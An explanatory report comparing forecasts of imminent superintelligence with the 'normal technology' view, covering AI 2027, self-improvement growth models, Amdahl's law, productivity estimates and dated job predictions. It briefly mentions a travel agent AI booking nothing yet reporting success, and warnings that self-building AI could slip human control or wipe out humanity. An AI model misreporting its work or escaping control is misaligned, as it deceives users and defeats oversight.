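# Imminent superintelligence or gradual adoption: what the two sides of the AI debate predict, and what the evidence shows

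## Who the two camps are and what they already agree on

Since OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022, people have argued about how far and how fast artificial intelligence (AI) will change the world. The debate is mostly about large language models, programs that learn from enormous amounts of text and can then write, answer questions, produce computer code and, as "agents", carry out tasks on a computer with little supervision. One group expects these systems or their successors to outperform people at nearly every mental task within about a decade, and often within a few years. Another group expects AI to be more like electricity or the internet, with powerful effects that eventually arrive, but no faster than companies, professions and laws can change. In this report, the first group are the believers and the second the pragmatists, and neither label is meant as praise or criticism.

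Much of the argument relies on the term artificial general intelligence (AGI), which is increasingly loose but usually means AI that matches human ability across all domains. Henry Papadatos of the French organisation SaferAI says that "AGI" made sense when AI systems could only play chess or Go, but means less now that they are fairly general. Antena 3's *Sfârșitul vine mai târziu, AI-ul nu va mai distruge lumea în curând*, a Romanian report of January 2026, relays his comments from The Guardian.

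Leading figures from both camps used a stricter definition, which they called strong AGI, in *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, their joint November 2025 essay in Asterisk. Strong AGI learns, adapts to new situations, works on its own and coordinates with other AI at least as well as top humans, and it does virtually everything people can do, faster and more cheaply. Superintelligence goes further and means AI that is far more capable than the best humans at virtually every cognitive task.

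### The believers' three claims

The philosopher Dan Williams (2026), in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, breaks the believers' view into three parts:

1. Imminent self-improvement. Within a few years AI will probably do most of the work of building better AI, and this loop, known as recursive self-improvement, will speed up progress dramatically.
2. Imminent superintelligence. The loop will quickly produce systems far beyond the most capable people.
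3. Imminent transformation. The world will change radically very soon afterwards, perhaps with a century of technological progress in a decade, where electricity and the internet took decades to change how people live.

Each claim combines a direction, a speed and a scale, and a person can accept one without the others. For example, *FP! Week In Review #41*, a July 2026 issue of the newsletter Faster, Please!, allows that superintelligence could arrive soon but dismisses as absurd a scenario in which real GDP grows by 50% in 2032 and by an average of 100% a year through 2037.

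The best-known statement of all three claims together is AI 2027, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI employee, published in April 2025 with Eli Lifland, Thomas Larsen and others. In the scenario, as summarised in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, AI agents improve gradually through 2025 and 2026. In 2027 coding agents become good enough to boost AI research substantially, AI passes the human level around the middle of that year, and superintelligence follows by early 2028. The writers were less confident in the date than the title suggests. When the scenario came out, Kokotajlo's median date for strong AGI was 2028, while Lifland and Larsen both gave 2031.

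### AI as a normal technology

Two weeks later, by coincidence, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor published *AI as Normal Technology* with the Knight First Amendment Institute. The essay gave the pragmatists much of their vocabulary. Narayanan and Kapoor count electricity and the internet as normal technologies too, so "normal" does not mean small. They use the phrase to describe current AI as a tool rather than a humanlike mind, to predict that its large economic and social effects will take decades, and to argue that people can and should stay in control of AI without drastic policy interventions.

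The prediction depends on distinguishing four things that headlines tend to confuse. Invention produces new methods, such as the large language model. Innovation turns methods into products. Adoption happens when a person, team or firm decides to use a technology. Diffusion is the wider social process through which adoption grows, and for a disruptive technology it may require new company structures, norms and laws. Access alone does not count as diffusion. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2025) points out that almost a year after ChatGPT gained "thinking" models, which reason at length before they answer, fewer than 1% of users used them on any given day.

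Narayanan and Kapoor criticize the believers' central concepts. One definition of AGI is a system that can perform all economically valuable tasks. They argue that this standard keeps changing, because when automation makes a task cheap, people move on to other work and different tasks become valuable. They also call the usual idea of superintelligence incoherent. Human ability includes human tools, and they see no useful sense in which AI is more intelligent than people using AI. The weak point in this argument is the assumption that the people still add something. Narayanan and Kapoor concede that in chess, a human partner can hardly do better than defer to the machine. They think few real-world tasks resemble chess in this respect, while the believers in effect expect that most will.

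The pragmatists expect AI's effects to be gradual even if its capabilities advance rapidly. Some readers came over to Narayanan and Kapoor's side after the disappointing launch of GPT-5 in August 2025, but the guide says they may have misunderstood this thesis, which does not depend on AI stalling. A breakthrough should not count against the thesis either, so it is hard to challenge with a test score. Its proponents themselves describe it as a very weak claim, almost a tautology to anyone who shares their picture of cause and effect. They also make some riskier predictions, such as that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting geopolitical events or at persuading people to act against their own self-interest.

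In *Arvind Narayanan on Why AI Isn’t All That Revolutionary*, an interview from July 2026, Mounk objected to the word "normal" because anything on the scale of electricity still feels pretty abnormal. Narayanan replied that ordinary policy tools can work if the change takes decades. If it takes only a year or two, he said, there is no time to help people find new skills and new jobs, and the only thing left to prepare for is mass joblessness.

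In July 2024, before either essay appeared, VentureBeat (2024) described "fault lines" between believers in imminent superintelligence and advocates of a more pragmatic approach to adoption. Steve Jones, an executive at the consultancy Capgemini, said that AI was "more of an organizational change than a technological one". The software company Intuit had paused its investment in agents until the technology matured. The article also promoted VentureBeat's own conference, and its claim that language models had plateaued now looks wrong. Still, the pragmatic attitude has persisted. Narayanan and Kapoor report that people responsible for AI strategy in various industries told them they had already been thinking along the same lines, though this is anecdotal evidence from interested readers, not a survey.

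### How soon, how dangerous, and whether to buy

Whether someone expects superintelligence soon does not determine whether they fear it or whether they are deploying chatbots.

eNCA's *Doomers and boosters* (2026), an AFP report, sorts the field by fear and not by date. Among those who warn of danger it lists Dario Amodei, who co-founded the AI company Anthropic, the computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has argued for two decades that a sufficiently powerful AI would wipe out humanity. Among those who want to build faster are the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen, the former White House AI adviser David Sacks and Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia. Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio, thinks their warnings overblown. He also doubts the route, and by VentureBeat's account considers language models an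 "off-ramp" from true AGI.

Prakash Narayanan, a techno-optimist commentator (not the Princeton professor), shares LeCun's calm but not his doubts. He expects recursive self-improvement within a year, but in a debate with Shapira, *There's ZERO Chance of AI Doom By 2050*, he put the probability of doom by 2050 at "literally zero". He argues that somebody has to pay for every data centre, and that this market will stop any one AI from taking control of the future.

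The camps differ much less on whether a company should use AI now. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *The Three AI Pills*, expects superintelligence and says that the leading laboratories do too, but he also thinks today's AI would be "Internet big" even if it never improved again. He describes four positions instead of two. Some people have not noticed what AI can already do, and some have noticed but expect little more. Others expect AI to do most digital work while daily life stays recognisable, and the last group expects it to do nearly everything better than people within their lifetimes. He calls only the last two positions reasonable. The classification reflects his own expectations, but it includes positions between dismissing AI and expecting superintelligence.

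The AI labs are courting the customers the pragmatists describe. OpenAI sends engineers to help clients such as the tractor maker John Deere use its models, including for pesticide recommendations to individual farmers. Anthropic, whose co-founder is one of the most prominent people warning about AI, went public on 19 November 2026.

The Contrarian's *The Other AIs*, from September 2026, argues that talk of AI's unprecedented power attracts funding and that a slowdown might give certain companies time to build up profits before a listing, although it grants that there are plenty of true believers. The accelerationists in AFP's account accuse people who warn about AI of being a front for companies that want regulation to crush their rivals. But Andreessen and Huang profit from rapid growth, Capgemini sells help with adopting AI, and Narayanan and Kapoor are expanding their essay into a book.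 On the believers' side, Jonas Vollmer, one of the AI 2027 team, works at a venture firm that invested early in Anthropic. Because people on both sides have a financial interest, their motives are a reason to check each claim but a poor way to choose between them.

Some people reject the terms of the debate. In Prospect's *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, the linguist Emily Bender complains that news coverage treats industry insiders as the experts, whether they promote AI or warn about it, and puts critics in a "sceptics box". In *Refusing "Normal Technology"*, a talk in a series on AI in education, Watters (2026) also rejects the pragmatists' label.

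Others hold positions between the two camps. Williams calls his position responsible AI scepticism. He accepts that capabilities are advancing rapidly and sees nothing in human thought that a machine could not in principle reproduce. But he expects self-improvement to be slower, superintelligence to be more uneven and less powerful, and transformation to be more gradual than the believers predict. He knows of no conclusive argument for these expectations, and thinks that even if the strongest sceptical arguments hold, the believers are right about the direction of change. Sebastian Mallaby, the biographer of the DeepMind founder Demis Hassabis, told Faster, Please! that the frontier of the technology is accelerating very fast but companies will need a good while to make it productive.

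Narayanan and Kapoor warn that mixing the two camps' views risks inconsistency, because each camp has its own account of how technology affects society. Mallaby's combination of fast progress at the frontier and slow deployment looks consistent enough, since their own account allows for it. On that reading, he is a pragmatist who is impressed by the technology.

### What the rivals signed together

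Nicholas Carlini, a computer scientist, wrote the first draft of the Asterisk essay after a workshop in July 2025 had revealed no strong near-term disagreements. Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen, Narayanan and Kapoor then rewrote it until they were satisfied it represented their views.

All of them accept that AI is broadly a normal technology until strong AGI exists. When a system takes over one task, the people who did it can probably switch to another. When it takes over one part of AI research, another part becomes the bottleneck, so research speeds up but not dramatically. Kokotajlo, Lifland and Larsen add that AI might stop being normal somewhat before the first strong AGI. All of them also accept that strong AGI within the next decade would not be normal at all. Narayanan and Kapoor give up little by accepting this, because it mostly follows from the definition of strong AGI. If a system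 learns new tasks better than people do, displaced workers have nothing to switch to.

More surprisingly, they all think it possible that by 2027 or 2028 AI will match or beat human experts on every capability benchmark in the technical reports for GPT-5, Claude 4 and Gemini 2.5, the leading models of 2025. Benchmarks are standard sets of problems on which developers test their models. High scores alone would not settle the debate, because the two sides disagree about how well these tests measure real work. Narayanan and Kapoor think they measure it poorly, and expect people to outperform the best AI in many jobs for at least the next 50 years. Kokotajlo, Lifland and Larsen accept that there is a gap between test scores and real work but think it is smaller. They treat some tests of research and software tasks as important evidence of how close AI is to automating its own development.

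Kokotajlo, Lifland and Larsen would not be much surprised if, at the end of 2029, AI still could not reliably handle a request such as "book me a flight to Paris" on an ordinary website, and neither would Narayanan and Kapoor. A system that does well on average can still make many kinds of rare errors that no travel agent would, such as getting lost in the website, booking nothing and then reporting success. Kokotajlo, Lifland and Larsen think such flaws will probably disappear within ten years, while Narayanan and Kapoor think it will take much longer.

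They also all expected that strong AGI would probably not arrive before 2029, and that in early 2029 people would still do most jobs and AI would not independently discover new science. Kokotajlo, Lifland and Larsen agreed "only barely". The prediction about science already looks less certain because, as Williams recounts, a mathematician at Anthropic working with the company's model Claude found a proof of the Riemann hypothesis in November 2026.

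The group also agrees on policy. Because nobody has yet solved alignment, the problem of training AI to behave as people intend, they think people should treat every system as possibly misaligned and give none of today's systems autonomous control of critical infrastructure or government decisions. They also think developers should disclose their safety measures and submit to independent audits, and governments should build the expertise to follow AI development. They consider the spread of AI through the economy generally good, but think rapid gains in capability made in secret would be dangerous.

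The two camps still disagree about where strong AGI could come from. Narayanan and Kapoor see generality as a property of a system and its environment together. They do not think a laboratory can produce strong AGI by making language models bigger. In their view, it would require a feedback loop with the real world, which limits how fast the loop can run. Kokotajlo, Lifland and Larsen see current systems as forerunners of strong AGI and expect progress to accelerate dramatically once AI fully automates AI research, a step that companies can take largely in-house.

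The two camps therefore disagree about dates. In November 2025 Kokotajlo, Lifland and Larsen gave median dates for strong AGI of 2030, 2035 and 2033, later than their estimates when they published AI 2027. According to Zvi's *Quickly, There's No Time*, Kokotajlo's group, the AI Futures Project, shortened its timelines a year later, after a report by METR, which evaluates AI models. Zvi also cautions that people who quote such dates often mean different milestones, since AI that can fully automate AI research may arrive before AI that can do every digital task. Narayanan and Kapoor give no date, and regard strong AGI as too far off for anyone to plan for usefully. They do not expect self-improvement to lead to superintelligence, because they think better technical design cannot remove obstacles outside the system. But they acknowledge that their whole thesis might be wrong, and that this becomes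 more likely if AI does achieve recursive self-improvement.

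## Arguments from theory: self-improving research against slow adoption

The believers argue that AI will do AI research and produce ever better AI, leading to a superintelligence that finds ways around whatever normally slows a new technology down. The pragmatists argue that an invention must first be turned into products, then people must start using them, and then organisations and laws must change. A delay at any step holds up all the later ones.

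Both sides accept that AI can speed up AI research somewhat. Those who predict imminent superintelligence expect this faster research to produce AI that is better at nearly everything. Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that it will. They also doubt that such AI would be adopted quickly, since an AI system cannot redesign a hospital or repeal a law by improving its own code.

### How research could speed itself up

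*On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)*, an essay on the automation of AI research, predicts that as self-improvement begins, the effective workforce of each leading American lab will grow within a year or two from thousands to tens of thousands and then hundreds of thousands, nearly all of them AI agents. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes the end point of this process, when AI systems can fully build their own successors, and warns that people might then find it harder to keep control of AI.

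In 1965 the mathematician I. J. Good wrote that an ultraintelligent machine could design even better machines, and that "there would then unquestionably be an intelligence explosion". *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026), by nine researchers, most of them economists, explains why "unquestionably" is too strong. It takes a standard model of economic growth, published by Charles Jones in 1995, and applies it to algorithmic efficiency, A, which measures how little computing power a developer needs to train a model to a given level of ability. Between 2019 and 2026, better algorithms cut the training needed to match GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, by a factor of 700.

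With research effort written as R, a common version of the growth equation is:

improvement in A per year = R^λ × A^(1−β)

The exponent λ (lambda) measures how much progress increases with research effort. If λ is 1, doubling the effort doubles the progress, and if it is lower, some of the added effort is wasted. The exponent β (beta) measures how quickly new ideas become harder to find. Dividing both sides by A gives the growth rate, R^λ × A^(−β). When β is positive and research effort stays the same, growth slows as A rises. Economists have found this pattern in industries from agriculture to semiconductors, which need more and more research to keep improving at the same pace.

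Now suppose that AI does all the research and that research effort rises in proportion to A. Replacing R with A makes the growth rate proportional to A^(λ−β). Growth accelerates if λ is larger than β, holds steady if they are equal and slows if λ is smaller. Researchers often express this as a ratio, r = λ/β, which has to exceed 1 for growth to keep accelerating. For example, with λ at 0.6 and β at 0.5, r is 1.2 and every doubling of A raises the growth rate by about 7%. If λ is only 0.4, r is 0.8 and every doubling lowers the growth rate by about 7%, so progress could slow down even with fully automated research.

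Nobody can observe λ and β directly, but when growth is steady, r equals the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort. Cunningham and colleagues use an estimate that efficiency triples each year and assume that research effort does too, because the labs' staff and stock of chips have both grown at roughly that pace. These rates put r at about 1, the boundary value.

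The estimate is uncertain because the same paper gives several efficiency figures: 1.5 times a year for the first phase of training at small scale, 2.5 times for that phase at the largest scale, and ten times for the whole development process. If research effort triples in each case, r is about 0.4, 0.8 and 2.1 respectively. Effort may also have grown faster than threefold, which would lower r. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing power used to run coding AI had grown 100-fold in six months.

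### Nine per cent where fifteen is needed

Research effort does not yet rise in proportion to A, because people still do much of the work. Cunningham and colleagues therefore split the loop into three factors: the response of research effort to AI capability, the response of capability to algorithmic efficiency, and r. The product of these factors must exceed 1.

Capability is measured here by the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), a single score that the research institute Epoch AI combines from many benchmarks. Gaining one ECI point takes roughly 15% better algorithms. If r is 1, that point must in turn add at least 15% to research effort, or each round of improvement will be smaller than the last. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Opus 4.7, so switching to it would have to make the company's research at least 15% more productive to keep improvement from slowing in this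 way.

The actual gain seems to be smaller. Opus 4.8 is 16 points above Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025 together with its first coding agent. At that time studies disagreed on whether AI helped programmers at all. In a later survey, Anthropic's staff estimated that Claude makes them about four times as productive, which over 16 points comes to about 9% a point. Cunningham and colleagues conclude that the loops are "not currently strong enough" to sustain an acceleration, though they appear to be getting stronger. They also think the fourfold figure is very likely too high. A METR survey of technical workers found gains of 1.4 to 2 times, or only 2% to 4% a point.

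The conclusion depends heavily on r. If algorithmic efficiency grows tenfold a year and r is 2.1, the threshold drops to about 7%, which 9% would exceed but the lower survey figures would not. The 9% is also an average over the whole period since February 2025, so the recent return could be higher, and the authors believe it has been rising.

Whitfill and Cunningham (2026), who co-wrote the paper, call its calibration "very loose" in a short METR note, also titled *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, and say they cannot rule out a long and rapid acceleration. The paper is more useful for deciding what to measure than for predicting what will happen. The labs could resolve much of the uncertainty by publishing how they divide their research spending among people, experiments and running AI agents.

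A loop below the threshold can still speed up research, but the research cannot keep accelerating unless the company also adds people or chips. Williams cites METR's finding that AI itself probably causes most of the current acceleration at Anthropic. That finding therefore does not show that the loop has become self-sustaining.

### What if the experiments stay slow?

Human and AI researchers both need computing power to test their ideas. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that only 10% of OpenAI's research computing power in 2024 went into final training runs, while the rest went into experiments and other training that did not directly produce a released model. If a lab had a hundred times as many researchers but the same number of chips, most of the researchers would be waiting for results.

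A simple formula, which computer engineers call Amdahl's law, shows how much the slow part matters:

speed-up = 1/((1−s) + s/k)

Here s is the share of the work that AI speeds up, and k is how many times faster AI does that share. Suppose a project takes 100 hours, and AI does 80 hours' worth of the work ten times faster. The project now takes 8 + 20 = 28 hours, which is about 3.6 times faster. Even if AI did its share instantly, the other 20 hours of work would remain, so the project can never run more than five times faster.

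| Share of the work that AI speeds up | Ten times faster | A hundred times faster | Instantly |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 80% | 3.6 | 4.8 | 5 |
| 95% | 6.9 | 16.8 | 20 |
| 99% | 9.2 | 50.3 | 100 |

Improving the AI from ten times faster to a hundred times faster speeds up research greatly when the AI does 99% of the work, but hardly at all when it does half. This is why the believers care so much about full automation. Thomas Kwa, in one of METR's *Notes*, uses a simple model to predict that AI will do 99% of AI research and development by about 2032. If he is right, research could gain modestly for a long time and then speed up sharply as full automation gets close.

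The 20 hours that AI did not affect now make up 71% of the 28-hour project. Economists call this pattern Baumol's cost disease, in which activities that barely improve take up a growing share of the total cost. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026), a study of AI and innovation, reports that work by Jones (2025) applies the same reasoning to science, where the steps hardest to improve limit what AI can add.

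The formula also implies that research speeds up less than fourfold when researchers become four times as productive. By one estimate, researchers' salaries made up around a third of the cost of training a model. If that third of the input becomes four times as productive and the rest stays the same, research as a whole runs only 1.33 times as fast.

The formula probably overstates the bottleneck, because it assumes that better research cannot make up for missing chips at all. Better researchers might choose more promising experiments or learn the same thing from smaller ones. In 2025, Whitfill and Wu tried to measure how far labour can replace computing power in AI research, but their results were inconclusive. Whitfill and Cunningham do not find overwhelming evidence for any of the proposed bottlenecks in data, chips or experiments.

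Those who expect imminent superintelligence can also reply that self-improving AI would help pay for its own computing power, because better AI brings in more revenue and investment. *Bridging Distant Ideas* describes a model in which runaway growth can occur despite bottlenecks if automation spreads across tasks fast enough. But running more chips requires electricity, buildings and permission to build. In the first three months of 2026, local opposition led developers to cancel at least 20 American data centre projects.

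A real acceleration could also be short. If the low-level code that runs calculations on a chip already reaches half of its maximum possible efficiency, for example, AI could improve it rapidly but could only double its efficiency before progress from that source ended. *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) compares an agent improving an algorithm to a robot picking apples. If the robot can reach only the low branches, the harvest starts quickly and then slows until someone builds a taller robot. Those who predict imminent superintelligence expect each generation of AI to be capable enough to build a more capable one.

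### The long way from a method to a changed workplace

Each of the pragmatists' stages has its own speed limit. In slides presenting the Knight First Amendment Institute essay, Narayanan illustrates the stages with computer programming. The invention is the large language model, and the innovation is a code editor with AI built in. Early adopters use such tools to make simple apps for themselves. Full adaptation might mean software tailored to each user.

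The capability-reliability gap lies between the first two stages. It is the difference between what a system can do in a good run and what it does reliably enough to be left unsupervised. A model that writes a correct program nine times out of ten is impressive in a test but would cause problems in a payroll system. Closing the gap takes engineering that test scores may not reflect, so Narayanan warns that evaluating a model does not show whether a product built on it is useful.

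The later stages depend less on engineers. People usually learn new tools slowly but predictably. Changing institutions is much less predictable because it often requires many parties to act together. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor give the example of air traffic control, which still runs on mid-20th-century technology even though everyone can see the drawbacks of the delay.

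They add two reasons why AI may disappoint even where people use it heavily. First, earlier software has already sped up many of the steps that AI is good at, so those steps rarely hold a workflow back. This makes s small in the bottleneck formula. Second, rivals in law and in scientific research may spend the time they save trying to outdo each other. If lawyers on both sides of a case can write twice as many motions, both will probably write more, and the case will end no sooner.

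The believers could accept all of this and answer that slow adoption limits only the use of AI, while the labs go on building superintelligence behind closed doors. Narayanan replies that use and development are linked. In *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, a debate with him in Asterisk, the AI forecaster Ajeya Cotra restates his argument using the examples of self-driving cars and travel-booking agents. Developers have to test such systems in the real world to find the failures the systems need to learn from. Collecting the data takes time, and people may not want to be test subjects while the developers fix the bugs. If many valuable skills have to be learned this way, slow adoption also slows development.

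The argument for slow adoption is convincing for driving, where a mistake can kill someone and rare situations turn up only after many miles. It is much weaker for AI research, because an agent trying to make a training program faster can run it, read the result and try again without involving customers or regulators. So the limits on speed are weakest in the kind of work that AI self-improvement would most depend on.

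Cunningham and colleagues allow for this by distinguishing narrow abilities, which help to improve algorithms, from broad abilities, which raise output in the rest of the economy. The loop requires only the narrow ones. AI could therefore keep getting better at programming, mathematics and other work that a computer can check, while improving slowly at managing a project or dealing with an unhappy client. They think a narrow acceleration is more likely in the near term than a broad one. Broad progress might still follow, for example if a narrow system discovered a way for models to learn new tasks from very few examples.

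A narrow acceleration would not fit either camp's predictions well. Narayanan and Kapoor concede that recursive self-improvement would make them more likely to be wrong, but they do not say which part of their thesis would fail. If self-improvement inside a lab produced broad abilities, it would contradict their claim that building such AI requires feedback from the world. Their claim about slow adoption in hospitals, courts and air traffic control could still hold, at least for a while. They do not seem to expect a partial failure, though. Their guide says that if they are wrong, they will probably be wrong wholesale.

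### Acemoglu's small number

In *The simple macroeconomics of AI*, first circulated in 2024, Acemoglu (2025) estimates how much AI would add to the economy if the pragmatists are right. He uses a version of Hulten's theorem, which says that the gain for the whole economy is roughly the share of tasks that a technology affects times the average saving on those tasks. If something makes up 5% of all costs and becomes 10% cheaper, the economy saves 0.5%.

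For AI, Acemoglu puts the share of tasks at about 4.6% and the average cost saving at about 14.4%:

0.046 × 0.144 = 0.0066

That is a productivity gain of about 0.66% over ten years, or less than 0.07% a year, which would be hard to detect in national statistics. The share is small because he counts only tasks that firms can automate profitably. His estimate of the saving may also be too high, since most of the evidence for it comes from tasks that are relatively easy for AI.

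*Contra Acemoglu on AI*, a reply on the Effective Altruism Forum, objects that Acemoglu's paper claims to cover the whole economy but leaves out the most important channels. Its main example is research. It argues that productivity growth might double if AI made research depend more on computing power and less on scarce scientists. The objection is fair, because a formula for cheaper tasks cannot capture a faster flow of inventions. But the omission does not show that the effect of research is large, and the uncertainty about r applies here too.

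The believers also object that the share of tasks is not fixed. Acemoglu's 4.6% is the share AI could profitably do when he made the estimate, and AI has improved a great deal since. Even if AI did those tasks for free, the gain would be only 4.6%, so anyone who expects a large effect has to argue for a larger share.

*Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* (2025) reruns Acemoglu's calculation with new numbers. In its experiments on consulting, data analysis and management tasks, people with AI were 1.81 times as productive as people without it, and the time they needed fell by 8% for each year of progress in the models. Five years of that trend would make them about 2.75 times as productive as people without AI, a gain of 175.1%. Multiplying that gain by a 19.9% share of tasks and labour's 57% share of costs gives about 20% over ten years, some 30 times Acemoglu's result.

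The increase from 4.6% to 19.9% of tasks accounts for a factor of about four in the difference, and the larger effect on each task accounts for a factor of about seven. The 19.9% counts all tasks that AI can automate, whether or not doing so is profitable, so it does not show that the profitable share has grown.

The 20% estimate is probably too high even on the study's own assumptions. Someone who is 2.75 times as productive does the same work in 36% of the time, which saves 64% of the labour cost rather than 175%. In the bottleneck formula, s is about 11% (19.9% of tasks times 57% of costs), so with k at 2.75 the economy produces about 7.8% more. If AI did those tasks instantly, the gain would be about 13%, still well short of 20%. Firms could exceed that limit only by shifting much of their activity towards the tasks that AI has made cheaper.

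Still, 7.8% is almost twelve times Acemoglu's estimate, so the believers are right that his result depends on his inputs. But the share of work that AI speeds up would have to grow much further to produce what they predict. If AI made half of all the work in the economy twice as fast, output would rise by a third, or about 2.9% a year for ten years. That would be a remarkable decade, but most pragmatists could still call it normal. A tenfold rise in output would require AI to do at least 90% of the work, even if it did that work instantly and at no cost.

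By definition, strong AGI could do virtually all of the work. But the formula counts only the work that people have handed over to AI. If a law, a union contract or a cautious manager reserves a task for a person, that task stays in the slow part however capable the AI is.

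## What each side expects to happen inside companies

How much work a company hands over to AI depends largely on how often the AI makes mistakes and how much it costs to find them. Believers expect agents to become reliable enough within a few years to do whole office jobs. Pragmatists expect people to stay in charge, and think supervising agents will become a large part of office work.

For an ordinary company, the two sides predict much the same thing until about the end of 2028. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and colleagues, 2025) describes the coding agents of 2025 as working "more like employees", taking instructions through workplace chat but often bungling tasks. In its scenario, the job market for junior software engineers is in turmoil by late 2026, while people who can manage and check teams of AIs earn very well. In the Knight First Amendment Institute essay, Narayanan and Kapoor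 also predict that more and more jobs will consist of controlling AI and specifying what it should do. They compare this with factory work, where people who once made things by hand now monitor assembly lines and deal with breakdowns.

Both sides also expect large organisations to move slowly. In *AI 2027*, the US Department of Defense wants the leading lab's AI, but its procurement process delays adoption. *AI 2027* also predicts, in a footnote, that most people will at first refuse to let agents buy things unsupervised, then allow small purchases as the agents prove reliable. *Anthropic's new research maps three wildly different futures for the AI economy* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, expects the technology to improve very fast but spread more slowly than most people assume. *AI can do the work. Companies still aren't sure they trust it*, a May 2026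 issue of Faster, Please!, argues that a new record for autonomous work will not by itself persuade companies to hand over control.

Some heads of AI companies expect much more by then.

### Predictions with dates

*Sam Altman says not even the CEO's job is safe from AI* (Angelo, 2026) reports that in February 2026 Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft AI, predicted that AI would completely automate white-collar work in a year to 18 months, or between February and August 2027. According to *Sam Altman says early superintelligence could arrive by 2028* (Deepali, 2026), OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the same month that early versions of true superintelligence might be only a couple of years away, and that by the end of 2028 more of the world's intellectual capacity could be inside data centres than outside them. He also cautioned that the timeline was uncertain. Intellectual capacity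 has no unit of measurement, so his claim about data centres will be hard to settle.

Suleyman's claim is easier to test. The AI researcher François Chollet, quoted by the journalist Derek Thompson, says AI cannot yet do any job from 2022 from end to end, even translation or customer support. A single clear exception would make Chollet's claim out of date, but for Suleyman to be right, AI would have to do nearly every office job.

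The AI Futures Project forecasts a narrower milestone, the "automated coder". This is AI so useful that a leading AI company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using it for coding. In the project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo moved his median date for this milestone from late 2029 to mid-2028. In a later update, the project calculated that progress at 75% of the pace in *AI 2027* would reach it in mid-2027. The project's forecasts assume that AI advances as fast as is technically feasible, with no government slowing it down. Since no company is likely to have to choose between its engineers and AI coding, a commenter on LessWrong's copy of the Q1 update suggests watching whether revenue from AI coding approaches the combined income of all software engineers.

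Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, made the best-known prediction about staffing. In May 2025 he told Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2025) that AI could wipe out half of all entry-level white-collar jobs and raise unemployment to 10–20% within one to five years. In a January 2026 essay, quoted in Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), he wrote that AI would "disrupt" half of those jobs. The newer wording is harder to test because a disrupted job may still exist.

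Peter McCrory, Anthropic's head of economics, wrote in July 2026 that he did not expect AI to raise unemployment noticeably over the next year. His forecast and Amodei's could both be right, because McCrory's ends almost three years earlier and covers all workers. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic's head of economics just explained why we haven't seen a white-collar bloodbath — yet*, presents McCrory's forecast as a rebuttal of Amodei. The two men agree that young people in the jobs most exposed to AI are the most vulnerable.

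A World Economic Forum article (March 2026) takes the pragmatic view that entry-level work will change but survive, with new hires reviewing AI output and passing complicated cases to experts. That may describe the remaining jobs well, but it leaves out how many there will be, and a firm probably needs fewer junior employees to check work than it once needed to do it.

Amodei's warning covers finance and law, where regulation is heavy. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to keep spreading slowly wherever mistakes have serious consequences. They compiled about 50 uses of machine learning to make decisions about individuals, including insurance risk prediction, and found that most still rely on decades-old statistics. The failure of a sepsis warning tool from Epic, a maker of hospital software, is one reason for caution. The tool looked accurate in the company's own tests but missed two thirds of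 cases in hospitals. Its inputs included whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, which gave away the answer during testing.

This evidence comes from tools that predict risks, so it may apply less to language models that read documents. Employers can also use AI heavily without cutting staff. The Mayo Clinic uses more than 250 AI models, mostly in radiology, and Prospect reports that the clinic employs 55% more radiologists than it did when Hinton advised people to stop training them.

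The AI Futures Project finds that the leading AI developer's revenue has so far grown tenfold for every 15-point gain on the ECI, about a year's progress at the current pace. It expects revenue growth to slow and assumes that Anthropic's revenue is now growing five- to sevenfold a year. *AI 2027* gave its fictional leading lab $35 billion in revenue for 2026. If that grew fivefold a year, it would reach $875 billion in 2028.

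Ara Kharazian, an economist at Ramp, which tracks business spending on AI, expects a price war to erode the labs' profits on tokens, the units of text they charge for. By Ramp's count, the price of a token fell 41% between March and September 2026, so customers would have to use about 70% more tokens to keep the labs' revenue level. Revenue could still rise sharply even if most of the benefit goes to customers. Anthropic told investors in 2025 that it was on track to break even by the end of 2028, according to Fortune (2026).

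Many companies are still running pilot projects, small trials that may never become part of normal work. In May 2025 Amodei predicted that companies would move from using AI to help people do their jobs to having AI do those jobs, perhaps in "a couple of years or less". In that case, better models would get many stalled pilots working. Narayanan and Kapoor think each organisation will have to work out for itself much of how to use AI, because a lot of what its staff know is not written down. They point out that factories gained little from electricity for decades, until owners rearranged the whole building around the production line.

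| Question | Believers | Pragmatists | Date | How it would be checked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomy of agents | Suleyman: AI fully automates white-collar work. Altman: early superintelligence | Narayanan and Kapoor: people move to specifying tasks and controlling AI | Suleyman: February–August 2027. Altman: about 2028. Pragmatists: no date | Whether companies run whole office jobs without anyone reviewing the work |
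| Entry-level jobs | Amodei: half could disappear, with 10–20% unemployment | World Economic Forum: the work changes. McCrory: no noticeable rise in unemployment due to AI | Amodei: May 2030 at the latest. McCrory: July 2027 | Unemployment figures and hiring of young people in exposed jobs |
| Regulated industries | Amodei: finance and law are among the fields that lose jobs | Narayanan and Kapoor: slow spread wherever errors are serious | Amodei: May 2030 at the latest. Pragmatists: decades | Share of claims, loans or diagnoses that AI decides alone |
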